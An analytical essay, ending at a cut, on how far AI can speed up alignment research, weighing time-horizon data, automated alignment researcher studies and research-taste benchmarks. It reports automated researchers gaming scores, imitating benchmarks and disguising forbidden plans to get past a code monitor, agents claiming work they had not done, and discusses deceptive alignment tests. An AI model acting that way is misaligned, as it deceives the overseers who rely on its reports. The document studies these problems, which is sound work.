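Tadepalli's estimate of the shrinking human share is harder to apply to alignment research because he ranks tasks by length, and a fuzzy task can be short. A researcher might take one afternoon to judge whether a better honesty score reflects an honest model, while an agent that can complete week-long coding tasks may still get it wrong. METR's test tasks have clearly defined goals and automatic scoring, so progress on them is weak evidence about tasks that have neither. If AI took over 90% of alignment research and then made no headway on the rest, the ceiling on the speedup would stop rising at a level that depends on σ.

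### The missing estimate for alignment research

No one has estimated σ among the tasks of alignment research. Tadepalli says no estimate exists for AI research as a whole either. He takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and the economy, and tries values from 0 to 0.83 in his simulations.

The available estimates are for other pairs of inputs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates σ between AI-generated code and human review at 0.25. At 90% automation, that value would give a ceiling of about 22. Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's code output that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate σ between researchers and computing power. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on how they measure computing power.

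σ may be lower in alignment research than in capabilities research. A hundred experiments can replace a good hypothesis only if someone can easily tell which of them worked. Chan and colleagues note that capabilities research has many clear measures of success, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boost where results are easy to check. A capabilities team can often keep the change that scores best, but an alignment team has only proxy measures of success.

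Suppose 5 of 100 candidate fixes make a model more honest. All 5 pass the benchmark, along with 10 others that only teach the model the style of the test, so one in three of the candidates that pass is genuine. If the team tests 1,000 candidates instead, 150 pass, and still only one in three is genuine. The extra experiments make up for a shortage of good hypotheses, but they also leave ten times as many results to interpret. Experiments can therefore be a substitute for judgement about which hypotheses to test and a complement to judgement about what the results mean. A formula with a single σ for all five components can't represent this difference.

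Better tests would make substitution easier. If a second benchmark also let through a tenth of the bad fixes, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only about one bad fix in the original hundred would pass both, along with the five good ones. More testing would then replace most of the judgement. But a model that has learned to look honest on one test may well look honest on the next, so the team would need tests that make mistakes for different reasons.

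## Coding, experiments and literature review

The 100-hour example assumed that AI makes coding and experiments 20 times faster and literature synthesis ten times faster. Researchers have measured AI's coding ability far more thoroughly than its ability to synthesize literature. The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, tracks how hard a task AI agents can complete, not how fast they work.

### Time horizons

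METR's automatically scored tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its analysts fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

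P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the horizon measure. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which METR needed because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at that rate, compared with a little more than threefold at the older one.

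A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. That is less than the factor of 20 in the example, though a team can also run many agents at once.

An agent that fails half of the time can still be very useful if a program catches the failures, because a researcher can run it again. But rerunning it helps less often than the 50% figure suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A second attempt could have changed the outcome only on the remaining third. If no program can check the work, someone has to find out which half of it is good, so a researcher may prefer to assign shorter tasks.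 If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to about seven hours at 80% reliability.

The horizons themselves are also uncertain. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, which gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours for the newest result.

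Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for tasks of about two to 30 minutes, length is almost unrelated to difficulty for AI. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length, so recent doublings of the time horizon are easier to compare with one another than with early ones.

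### From test tasks to research code

METR's tasks are cleaner than most research. METR times people who come to each task without background, like a new employee, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a program's score. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

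Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks are lower than the time horizon suggests. With a 27-hour horizon and β at 1, an agent should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, based on measurements OpenAI published in November 2026. The two figures may not describe the same models, and finishing without any help is a stricter standard than passing an automatic test. But the gap is in the direction one would expect from METR's warnings.

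The agents' success also varied greatly within technical work. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a model after training. Treating coding and experiments as one component with one speedup hides this unevenness. Suppose that 40 of the 45 hours in the example go 20 times faster, but the other five, spent on the harder coding tasks, do not speed up. Coding and experiments then take seven hours instead of 2.25. Their speedup falls from 20 to about 6.4, and the project's falls from 3.0 to 2.6.

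### The automated research loop

Coding agents can also run a whole cycle of experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs) each look for training methods that reduce one alignment failure. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports the study behind the deception example.

In each run, four agents first survey the literature. Five AARs, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their results stop improving. Each one reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes up its first choice as a short paper, with the reasoning, the training objective and the source of the data. The system freezes this paper before the experiment, so the AAR can't invent a justification after seeing the result.

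Before any training, a monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data, copy the behaviour of the AAR or another frontier model, or generate data with a larger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes. If both monitors approve the method, the AAR trains the target model, and a separate program scores it. The result and the code go onto a leaderboard and a forum that all five AARs can read, so that they can extend one another's methods. The AAR then starts a new session with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

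A team of five AARs scored roughly 150 methods for each failure in 48 hours. That is 240 hours of AAR time, or at most about 1.6 hours per method, including half an hour of training. Even if the AARs read, wrote and programmed instantly, the loop could run only about three times faster unless training became shorter. The AARs could try so many methods because the experiments were short. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days. If one test took three days, an AAR could complete two in a week.

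The leaderboard ranks methods by how much of the possible improvement they achieve. If a model scored b on a benchmark before training and x afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method has closed a fraction

c = (x − b) / (1 − b)

of the gap. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of it. Each failure has between three and five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their fractions. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 8% of the gaps scores about 27%, while an ordinary average would give it 36%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an AAR can't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

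### The ten failures and the tests of the fixes

For each failure, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the AARs.

| Failure | Behaviour the AARs tried to reduce | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | A different dataset, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | An unseen family of disguises |
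| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output | A model that uses tools as an agent |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
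| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits with Petri, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. Methods that the AARs developed against only one benchmark, rather than several, did not generalise.

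Some of the hidden benchmarks were harder tests than others. A model trained on single messages faces a real change of setting when it must resist hidden instructions while using tools. Unseen games from a benchmark that the AARs had already optimised for are much closer to the original test. When the hidden benchmark is that close, Petri is stronger evidence, because it generates new scenarios and Chen and colleagues did not use it to choose among the methods.

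The check on general capability was loose, because a method failed only if the model's score dropped so far that the uncertainty ranges before and after training no longer overlapped. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that usually takes a drop of 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report in the online version of the study that instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They describe the check as ruling out a collapse, so the model may still have become somewhat less useful as its behaviour improved.

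Chen and colleagues found that the AARs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an AAR resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, an AAR built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would try hard. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from earlier in 2026 as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. That study examined automated researchers working on weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

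Most of the target models were small, with two to seven billion parameters. In a further experiment, 12 AARs worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter model, and they reduced all ten failures together.

Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to what AI companies want to do, where one model helps align a stronger successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. It had only about 2,400 examples, whereas published training pipelines for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, while Anthropic's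 training of the released model had to achieve much more than a good score on ten failures.

### Thirty human ideas

To compare the AARs with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. Every researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times.

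The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the AARs took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the score. On the other four, the AARs took 8.6 hours on average.

An AAR also costs only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five AARs for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and a researcher who used all eight hours would cost $1,200.

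Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted one version of an idea and never saw a result, while the AARs could test an idea, look at the score and revise the idea. A researcher with two days and the same chips might have done much better. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies may have had more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas.

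Picking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the AARs' results. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The best of four or five human ideas would be inflated much less, particularly since each idea had three training runs. This bias does not explain the improvements on the hidden benchmarks, but it makes the size of the AARs' lead over people uncertain.

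Chen and colleagues then tested whether starting from a human idea would help. They compared 30 new runs, each given one of the human ideas, with 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction. An AAR with a human idea had to first implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five AARs five different human ideas did not help either.

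When an AAR can test many methods against a fixed score, a good first guess may save it only a few attempts. Both groups also read a survey of the same literature, so the AARs without a human idea could still draw on many human ideas. The result is about choosing a training method, which is only a small part of research taste.

### The work people did first

Before an AAR started, people had made most of the decisions that define a research project. They had chosen the ten failures, the way to measure each one, the target models, the rules and the limit on computing power.

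Choosing benchmarks took manual work. Before accepting one, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 of a model's responses. They also had to avoid benchmarks on which the target model did so well that there was nothing to fix, or so badly that it might lack the ability. People have to repeat this work as models improve and outgrow old benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for future research, in which people would choose or build the benchmarks, AARs would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods. Of the five components, the AARs in this study did nearly all of the coding, experiments and literature synthesis, and people did the formulation. The method depends on a benchmark, so if a failure is too new or too rare to have one, the AARs would have no score to work with.

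### Literature review

The survey at the start of each run is an example of automated literature synthesis. Its four agents cover general methods of safety training, methods for the particular failure, the causes and measurement of that failure, and recent work in neighbouring areas. The agents are copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than the one that runs the AARs.

Each entry in the survey explains a method's main idea and when it is likely to help, then lists the steps and settings needed to reproduce it. AARs can add entries during the run. In the sycophancy run, for example, one AAR combined two recent papers on how models forget old abilities during training and worked out how to apply them to a model with about two billion parameters.

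Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run without the survey to find out whether it helped. The share of the gap that the AARs closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum reduced the share less, from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system scored 29.4% in one comparison and 23.3% in the other. That difference is about as large as the apparent effect of the forum, so the ranking of the parts could easily change with more runs.

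Existing literature may also have narrowed the search. 98% of the AARs' methods for sycophancy and 95% for power seeking belonged to one family, which built on a well-known paper. The AARs did leave the usual approach for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, where another worked better. But when Chen and colleagues added a filter that accepted only novel methods, the winning method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audit than the one from the ordinary run, while the one for sycophancy did worse.

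Literature synthesis is therefore useful enough to automate in this setting, but that does not mean it is solved. The test without the survey measured whether the survey led to better training methods, not how accurately its entries described their sources or how many relevant papers it left out. Experiments provide some protection against inaccuracy, since a recipe with a serious mistake will probably score badly. They provide very little protection against omissions, because a method that nobody found is not tested.

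Reviewers can estimate how many papers a search missed by comparing it with a second, independent search. If the first finds 40 relevant papers, the second finds 50, and 20 appear in both, then the second found half of the first search's papers and probably about half of all relevant papers. This suggests that there are about 100 relevant papers and that the two searches together missed about 30. Chen and colleagues' agents read the shared survey before adding to it, to avoid duplicating one another's work, so their results can't be compared in this way. Two copies of the same model would also tend to miss the same papers, which would make the estimate of missed papers too low.

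In the example, if a researcher spent two hours looking for papers that the agents had missed, literature synthesis would take three hours instead of one, and the project's speedup would fall only from 3.0 to 2.8. Skipping this check could waste far more time if a missed paper had already shown that the team's definition of deception does not work. Conceptual research may not include an experiment that would expose the mistake, so the team might not notice it until another researcher who knows the paper reads the finished work.

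## Formulating problems and choosing directions

Chen and colleagues could assign the problem of deception to automated researchers because people had already defined it and built benchmarks for it. *Deceptive alignment* is much harder to define precisely. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and testing so that it will be deployed, but has other aims that it would pursue later. Researchers need something to measure before they can test a model for this.

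Researchers who want to know whether a model has a hidden aim could tell it that nobody is watching and check whether its behaviour gets worse. But a well-meaning model might take the message as permission to ignore some rules and behave differently, and a deceptive one might recognise the test and behave perfectly. The researchers have to decide what counts as an aim, how a model with a hidden aim would differ from one that is merely inconsistent, and which signs a model could not fake. An agent can quickly write the code for such a test, but it is much harder to work out whether a good score would mean that the model is safe.

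Choosing directions involves judgements that are harder still to check. Suppose a team must decide whether to spend next year on the risk that AI systems manipulate people or the risk that they could help someone build a biological weapon. The team has to estimate how likely each threat is, how soon it might arrive, how much the team's work would help, and what other teams will do anyway. A year later, the team still will not know what it would have achieved with the other choice.

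### Africa's four categories

David Africa of the AI Security Institute argued in March 2026 that problem formulation and strategic judgement are the main bottleneck in alignment research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) names five properties that determine how quickly AI will automate a task: whether the output is easy to check, whether the task is well specified, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task draws on. These properties tend to go together, so Africa sorts research tasks into four categories.

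| Category | Example from alignment research | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Near-full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Week-long autonomous tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| C. Formulation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | A gain of about two times, and no step change within 18 months |
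| D. Strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should work on | The last to go, with no substantial automation within 18 months |

Category C, which Africa calls formalization, consists of formulating problems. Category D consists mostly of choosing directions, but also includes weighing different pieces of evidence about whether a model is trustworthy.

Africa thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck in category C. Three of the five explicitly lacked a precise question. One open question was what a model's "persona" is. It could be a cluster in the model's internal activations, a hidden statistical factor, or a state the model tends to return to. An AI system can suggest 20 such definitions in a minute, but Africa doubts it can tell which one captures the original concern.

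Africa's figure of two is a guess, and he does not define exactly what would double. He described the quantitative evidence on formulation as "Thin!" and asked readers to tell him about any good benchmarks. The 100-hour example assumed that AI makes formulation 1.5 times faster. Using Africa's figure of two instead would save another two and a half hours and raise the project's speedup from 3.0 to about 3.25. If AI made formulation 20 times faster, as it does coding in the example, the project's speedup would be about 4.2.

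Africa also reports a disagreement about whether category D matters. The optimists he had heard from thought that researchers could mostly do without strategic judgement if several independent lines of evidence could establish that a model is safe. Collecting that evidence would be work for categories B and C. These optimists did not claim that AI would soon take over strategic judgement.

### The forecasts so far

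Africa's window for category A runs from September 2026 to March 2027. Agents already handle most standard experiments, but Udinmwen reports that in November OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Near-full automation by March would require rapid progress on the harder coding tasks.

He also forecast METR's time horizon, which stood at about 14.5 hours in March, though one of his contacts thought this too high. He expected it to reach about two full days by October if it doubled every 129 days, or about 30 hours at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours, just below his lowest forecast, even though they measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is shorter than his central forecast assumed. At the measured rate, 27 hours in November corresponds to between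 five and six hours in March. METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime, so the forecast's starting point was probably too high on the new scale.

Africa underestimated how soon AI would automate mathematics. He expected AI to automate well-specified mathematical work 6 to 12 months after machine-learning experiments. Eight months after he made that prediction, AI systems were settling problems that had been open for decades.

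His 18-month forecasts for formulation and strategic judgement run until September 2027, and both have held up so far. In METR's test of designing AI evaluations, which is close to category C, models produced nothing useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On strategic judgement, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies in early 2026, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. The assessment is weaker evidence about ability than METR's test, because companies may be slow to delegate decisions that AI could already make well.

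### Feedback, examples and agreement

Models became good at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This method works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers received about 150 scores in 48 hours. A team that chooses a new direction every year gets only one result a year and must judge for itself whether that result was good.

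Models also have few examples of how researchers choose questions. A published paper presents the question that worked and usually leaves out the ones the researchers dropped and why they dropped them. Anyone training a model to choose questions would need that information too.

Experienced researchers also disagree about what a good choice is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but novel attacks still get through in deployment. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

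Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, agreement with researchers from outside that discussion rose to 68%. Fewer than a fifth of the judgements were made with that much confidence.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. Nearly every other model was within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

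Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. This tendency may be easier to correct than generally poor judgement.

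Agreement with researchers is only a proxy for taste, since a model that disagrees with them may be right. *TastyBench* used another proxy, testing whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a project's worth.

### Taste measured by results

Researchers can run the experiments a model proposes instead of relying on opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for eight machine-learning tasks, including making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single data-centre chip.

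Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task set the standard. The measure of taste is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, versus $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The speed at which models match an expert's result is therefore improving faster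 than their ability to surpass it.

This is strong evidence that AI can choose the next experiment well when the problem is fixed and a program scores every attempt. Such decisions are part of choosing directions, which took ten hours in the 100-hour example, with no help from AI. If six of those hours were spent on decisions within the project, and AI made them ten times faster, the project's speedup would rise from 3.0 to 3.6. The other four hours would be spent deciding which problem to work on, a task Jaffe and Sherburn did not test.

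Another model checked the originality of the models' methods and, among 540 submissions, found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most tuned or combined existing methods. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so this comparison does not show that people are more original than models when both have 40 chip hours.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test of originality by asking agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The target was a successful human innovation, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match if asked.

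### Open-ended questions

On four of the *TasteVal* tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the score, so the models had to build their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see their scores, so the comparison was also unfair to the models. Still, the result suggests success on a well-specified benchmark carries over only partly to messier work.

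Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and let agents decide what to measure and how to test it. The researchers, who included Africa, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the result. According to 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *智能的边界*, one of the questions was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, which is close to Africa's own example of a formulation problem.

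Each agent had six days and about $3,000 of credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help and ran hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, describes how the agents went wrong. They committed to a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method stopped working, and kept narrowing their conclusions until little of interest remained. They also left much of their time and computing power unused.

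Two papers are a small sample, and someone who has already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. The agents also used Opus 4.8, an older model with a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, compared with 2.3 for Opus 5.5. Some experts thought that tighter constraints on the agent would have prevented some of the mistakes. None of this fully explains why the agents did competent engineering but made poor use of it.

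*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites this study and argues that a "growing chasm" separates AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers from performance on open-ended ones. The study supports the claim that there is a gap, but a single round of tests cannot show that it is growing. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The *TasteVal* results also show no sign of growth, since withholding the score reduced the older and newer models' multipliers by similar proportions. Even if ability on both kinds of task grows at the same rate, ability on open-ended tasks will remain behind and continue to limit the speedup.

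Agents sometimes failed even when human experts chose the direction for them. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck et al., 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished directions for follow-up papers, along with conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. A better choice of direction would not have fixed most of these papers, because they failed an integrity check, for example by claiming work that the agent had not done or reporting numbers that contradicted its own records.

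### Letting agents pick the question

Kanke gave agents more freedom. Each of six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. The agents ranked their proposals, and a separate agent ran all of them regardless of rank. Model judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would think of, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction.

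The agents were not especially good at recognising their best ideas. Their first choice was the most valuable of the five proposals 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke did not have human researchers rank the same proposals, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models came close to the broad directions that each field pursued, but their concrete approaches matched the published ones much less often. This measure counts a good idea as a failure if nobody published it.

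*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong and colleagues found models stronger on directions than on approaches, but they measured similarity to human work, while Hall and Myers measured quality. The two results can both hold because naming a topic that a field will study is easier than finding a better question than an expert's, and a well-designed study need not resemble the published one.

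### Solving problems that mathematicians had already stated

The best evidence that AI systems can have important ideas comes from mathematics. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two results from late November. Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a faster method for another decades-old problem, finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had checked, simplified and clarified them.

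In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

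These results make it hard to argue that AI lacks the originality for research. But mathematicians had stated all three problems precisely, and knew they mattered, long before any AI system worked on them. Computer programs could also check the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace result. In Africa's terms, finding a new proof strategy belongs to category B. His team's difficulty was that most of its agendas did not yet have a precise question to give to a mathematician or an AI system.

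Mathematical work involves some formulation. To find a long proof, a mathematician has to invent intermediate definitions and guess which smaller results are worth proving, and AI systems evidently do this well. These definitions can be tested by whether they help prove the theorem. A definition of deceptive alignment has no equivalent test, and researchers could prove many theorems about one that leaves out the dangerous cases.

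Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help their automated researchers. This finding has the same limitation, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

### Search in place of taste

Leike suggests that models could try many things and filter the findings, which is already cheap for small experiments. A single agent in Kanke's study could propose five experiments and have them carried out for about $15. Africa describes a similar approach at Anthropic, where researchers might run ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive one on a large model. He also reports the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine learning, but that theoretical computer science will be slower because it is hard to check whether an abstraction has left out something important.

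Generating more proposals does not always add much variety. When Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, the proposals' match with human research levelled off well below the human level. Models tend to produce the same ideas. For one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models, working alone and in teams, produced the same experiment first all eight times. Running more copies of these models will not help much if they rarely produce the idea a project needs.

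A team could also have a model predict which experiments will work, then run only those. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested a simple version of this by asking models which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Jaffe and Sherburn later asked models to predict the actual scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from naively guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

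Kanke's agents also forecast their own results. He scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the average success rate. A fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts.

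If a model approves most research proposals, it is a poor filter, because people still have to read most of them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals with human reviewers' ratings of their soundness, and Kanke cites it as evidence that models are strongly biased towards approval.

More reasoning may improve models' taste. Africa speculates that taste could be a product of reasoning and search, in which case it might improve suddenly as general reasoning improves. Two results fit this idea. On *TasteVal*, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it reasoned more between experiments, and Fable 5's agreement with safety researchers rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest. But Fable 5 was the only model in Baig and colleagues' study that improved consistently with more effort.

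frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising. Agents could build a hundred tests for deceptive alignment and run them all, and the team would still have to decide which of them, if any, detects it.

Faster research lets a team try more directions in the same time. If AI help made whole projects three times faster, the team that had to choose between manipulation and biological weapons could spend four months on each and the rest of the year on the more promising one. It would then lose four months to a poor first choice instead of a year. But it would still have to compare progress on two threats that have no common measure.

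## Interpreting results and judging whether a model is safe

A team that uses AI to run ten times as many experiments has ten times as many results to interpret. Someone has to check whether the code behind each result measured the right thing and whether the effect could be due to chance. The team also has to compare the results, because two experiments with the same flaw are weaker evidence than two with different flaws. Ten results form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. At half an hour per check and a minute per comparison, ten results take just under six hours and a hundred take more than 130. Grouping similar experiments saves much of this time, but the team must first work out which experiments are similar in ways that matter.

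In the 100-hour example, AI cuts the time spent on interpretation from 20 hours to ten. That assumption may be too hopeful, because each result could become harder to interpret as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Without a chain of thought, researchers have to look for the cause of a result in the model's internal activations, which takes more work.

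### The overall safety assessment

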